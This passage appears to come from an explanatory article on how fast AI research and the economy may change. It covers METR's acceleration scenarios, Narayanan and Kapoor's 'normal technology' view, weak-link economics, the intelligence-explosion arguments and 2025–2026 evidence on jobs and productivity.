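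METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over a year, and very different courses of progress can have the same average. Each of the four courses in the table produces as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as 1.9 years at the old rate. The last column converts later progress into points on Anthropic's index, which rose by about 15 points a year at the old rate.

| How the pace changed | Pace in October 2026 | Further gain by April 2027 |
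|---|---|---|
| Jumped once in October 2025, then stayed constant | 1.9 times | 15 points |
| Rose by the same amount each month | 2.8 times | 25 points |
| Rose by the same percentage each month | 3.2 times | 33 points |
| Doubled with every 0.9 years' worth of progress | 4.3 times | Infinite by February |

The first course is a gradual takeoff. The last is hyperbolic and would have to break down before February, but a takeoff that followed it even part of the way would be sudden. In April 2026, halfway through the year, the four courses would have been within about 5 points of each other. Mythos Preview was about 5 points above the earlier trend, so one unusually large model can make it hard to tell which course progress is following.

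The commenter dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. This pattern is closer to the first course than to the others. Cotra considers compounding the reasonable default and calculates that naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's data on automation, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

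If AI stopped getting better at research, progress would slow again rather than continue at a constant pace. By the third step of Cotra's argument, AI's help must keep growing to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. The outcome depends on whether each gain in AI's ability adds more to research than the next gain requires. *r* is meant to capture this, and one year of faster progress is not enough to determine it.

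By April 2027, the scores should narrow the possible explanations. A gain of about 15 points would favour a one-time increase, while a gain of 30 or more would be hard to explain without compounding, unless Anthropic had also sharply increased its training compute. If Google DeepMind or OpenAI showed a similar change, the acceleration would be less likely to come from how Anthropic's models are scored.

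Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research need not quickly produce a superintelligence that is good at everything, because companies are aiming so narrowly at coding and AI research. Scores on tasks that a computer can check might then climb steeply while AI's judgement about what to study hardly improved, and the index would still miss this. Epoch AI could look for it by repeating its test with a method that people developed too recently for any model to know. If the best model still achieved 15 percent of the method's gain, people would remain the bottleneck however much code AI wrote. If models began to match such methods regularly, the main remaining limits would be compute and the time that training runs take.

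## How quickly AI changes the economy, 2025–2026

An AI laboratory can double its pace of research while hospitals, factories and law firms change little. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI would take decades to transform the economy. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they did not mean unimportant. They rejected the idea of a fast takeoff and thought that superintelligence, as usually described, was an incoherent concept.

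### From the laboratory to the workplace

The essay distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk, Narayanan divided the spread into early adoption and a much slower stage in which organisations restructure around the technology.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software |
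|---|---|---|
| Invention | Electromagnetism, direct and alternating current | Language models that can write code |
| Products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Factory owners replace the steam engine and keep everything else | Programmers try out agents and learn to supervise them |
| Reorganisation | Owners redesign factories around electric power | Hardly begun; perhaps custom software for every team |

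Better models do little to speed up the last stage, because most of the obstacles are outside the models. Narayanan's list includes old computer systems, professional know-how that the models can't access, and laws that forbid some uses. The number of users can also overstate progress. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Even if AI doubled what people got done in those hours, total output would rise by no more than 3.5 percent.

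Unreliable agents are another obstacle. Suppose an agent gets 70 percent of its tasks right, each task would take a person an hour, and checking each result takes 12 minutes. If the failures are unpredictable, the person has to check everything and redo 30 percent of it. That takes an average of 30 minutes per task, which makes the person twice as productive. If the agent always succeeds at the same 70 percent, the person can skip the checking and do only the other 30 percent. That takes an average of 18 minutes per task, which makes the person 3.3 times as productive. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

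### Electric motors in factories

Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganisation to take decades partly because it did with electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, and their share did not reach half until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used this history in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

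A steam-powered factory had one huge engine. According to History News Network, owners stacked the production line on several floors around it, and drive belts carried the power to the machines, all running at the same speed. The first owners to try electricity replaced only the engine and kept this arrangement, so they gained little. Later, owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in whatever order suited the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electric power saved energy, but that the more important gain was greater output from the same capital and labour.

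The delay was partly a sensible choice. In a passage quoted by Faster, Please!, David blames "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". This applies less to AI, because a company can usually run a new model on the computers and internet connection it already has. Factories also had to change how they trained, hired and managed people, which is a closer parallel to AI. But the forty-year delay comes from only one technology, and David's working paper *Computer and Dynamo* stresses that such transitions depend on accidents of history.

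### The weak-link argument

Economists have another reason to expect slow change, which Thorstad also raised about AI research. If a product requires several steps, the slowest essential step limits how much anyone can produce, as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. When AI speeds up only part of a job,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

where *a* is the share of working time that AI takes over and *s* is how many times faster AI does that part.

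| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Narayanan says coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for it. Even if coding and debugging became instant, the other two-thirds would take as long as before, so engineers would be only 1.5 times as productive.

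The economist Tyler Cowen expects human bottlenecks to keep growth low. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports his estimate that AI will raise growth from about 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. At that rate, the economy would be about 10 percent larger after twenty years than it would be without AI.

However, the same formula allows growth to accelerate. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the economy's original work every two years and performs that work instantly, while the people it replaces move to the remaining tasks. Output can rise by 11 percent in the first two years, by 25 percent as AI's share goes from 50 to 60 percent, and by 100 percent as it goes from 80 to 90 percent. Weak links are a good reason to expect a slow start, but they restrain growth less as the share of work done by humans shrinks.

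### Arguments for faster change

Many critics doubt that there will be any work left that AI cannot do. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything people can. The blogger suggests that companies could teach AI any missing skill by paying people to be recorded at work and training the next model on the recordings. This might work for many tasks, but it does not show how long the last few would take. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply from 2026, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but objects that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies.

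AI also spreads differently from electric motors. A developer can give millions of customers a better model overnight. AI could then help with its own adoption, for instance by rewriting old software to work with it or by training staff. But an agent that people have to check constantly won't save them much work. Managers and legislators would also still have to agree to the changes.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They distinguish a technology explosion, in which AI rapidly produces new inventions, from an industrial explosion, in which physical production also grows rapidly. An industrial explosion would need robots and automated factories that could build more of themselves. If such factories started at a thousandth of the size of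 all other industry and doubled every year, they would be only about an eighth as large after seven years but would catch up after ten.

Construction would slow this down. Chan and colleagues, who take a software intelligence explosion seriously, write that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Better computing hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction, and a new data centre can wait years for a connection to the power grid. Grid delays limit the number of computers companies can run more than they limit AI's abilities. If algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, existing computers could do 27 times as much after a three-year wait.

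Narayanan's main example of a bottleneck is medicine, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. This would delay the first drugs designed by a superintelligence, but it would not limit how many arrived together afterwards if hospitals could find enough patients to run many more trials at once. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also treat bottlenecks as something people can change, and ask whether drug testing can become faster.

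AI's harms could spread faster than its benefits. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each vaccine dose. Slow economic change is therefore weak evidence that security risks will also grow slowly.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view

The 2025 essay hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to achieving. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In May 2026 Narayanan told a seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that people should take seriously the possibility of AI automating most cognitive work, though he still expected the effects to unfold over decades.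 By July he considered recursive self-improvement achievable in a laboratory, and claimed only that the framework would hold "unless and until" something like it caused a discontinuity. In November he and Kapoor announced STABL, a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

These changes fit the evidence that AI research is speeding up, but they also make the theory harder to test, because rapid progress in laboratories no longer counts against it. Narayanan and Kapoor did make one fairly clear prediction in 2025, that the world of 2027 would look pretty much as it did then. In late 2026 that still looked right for overall employment.

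### Use of AI, jobs and productivity

Many people use AI at work, but many of them only occasionally. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46 percent of American adults used language models at work by the middle of 2025. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the consulting firm PwC found in August 2026 that 53 percent of American employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32 percent used it often. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them does not show how fast use grew.

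Companies have overestimated AI's effect on their staffing. Rike and Buchanan report that 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next survey, 14 percent said it had, and two thirds reported little or no change.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown (2026) describe in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million below the 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly cut hiring rather than laid people off.

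Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, according to the study. The timing supports this explanation. April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do very little office work unaided, so AI is very unlikely to have started the decline, though it may well have prolonged it.

Even if AI caused the whole gap and white-collar output stayed on its old path, output per white-collar worker would be only about 4.7 percent higher than otherwise, a gain of 1.3 percent a year since April 2023. *Rough time for office workers* (Burning Glass Institute, 2026) puts the core white-collar sectors at over 40 percent of American output. If both reports count roughly the same jobs, AI would then have added about half a percentage point a year to national productivity growth. That is about what Cowen expects, and far too little to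 suggest an economic explosion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have better evidence that AI caused some of the change. Using payroll records up to September 2025, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it. They also controlled for shocks that hit a whole company, which makes interest rates a less likely explanation. A general hiring freeze remains a possible explanation, since it could also hurt beginners most.

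Young people may also have found work elsewhere. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the count included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The study cannot rule out a small effect, or a shift into worse jobs.

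Layoff announcements are the weakest evidence. In every case Narayanan and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure and had a reason to blame AI. But steady employment is not good evidence that AI is having little effect, either. Radiologists use AI enthusiastically, and their jobs and wages were still rising in May 2026, as the journalist Derek Thompson noted. When scans become cheaper to read, doctors may order more.

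### When the economy would catch up

AI's abilities could rise suddenly while the economy changes gradually, because a superintelligence that only gave advice would affect the economy only as fast as people acted on that advice. In office work, the economy would begin to catch up with AI's abilities when AI could do the last steps still done by people and businesses trusted it to do them without checking its work. Software companies would probably change first, since they need little physical construction and few permits.

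Factories, mines and hospitals would take longer because they would also need robots able to do most physical work, enough factories to make those robots, and governments willing to let them operate. If robots could build and run the factories that make them, growth would depend mainly on how quickly the robot industry could double. Until then, Christiano's test based on world output might show little change, even if the best models were very capable.
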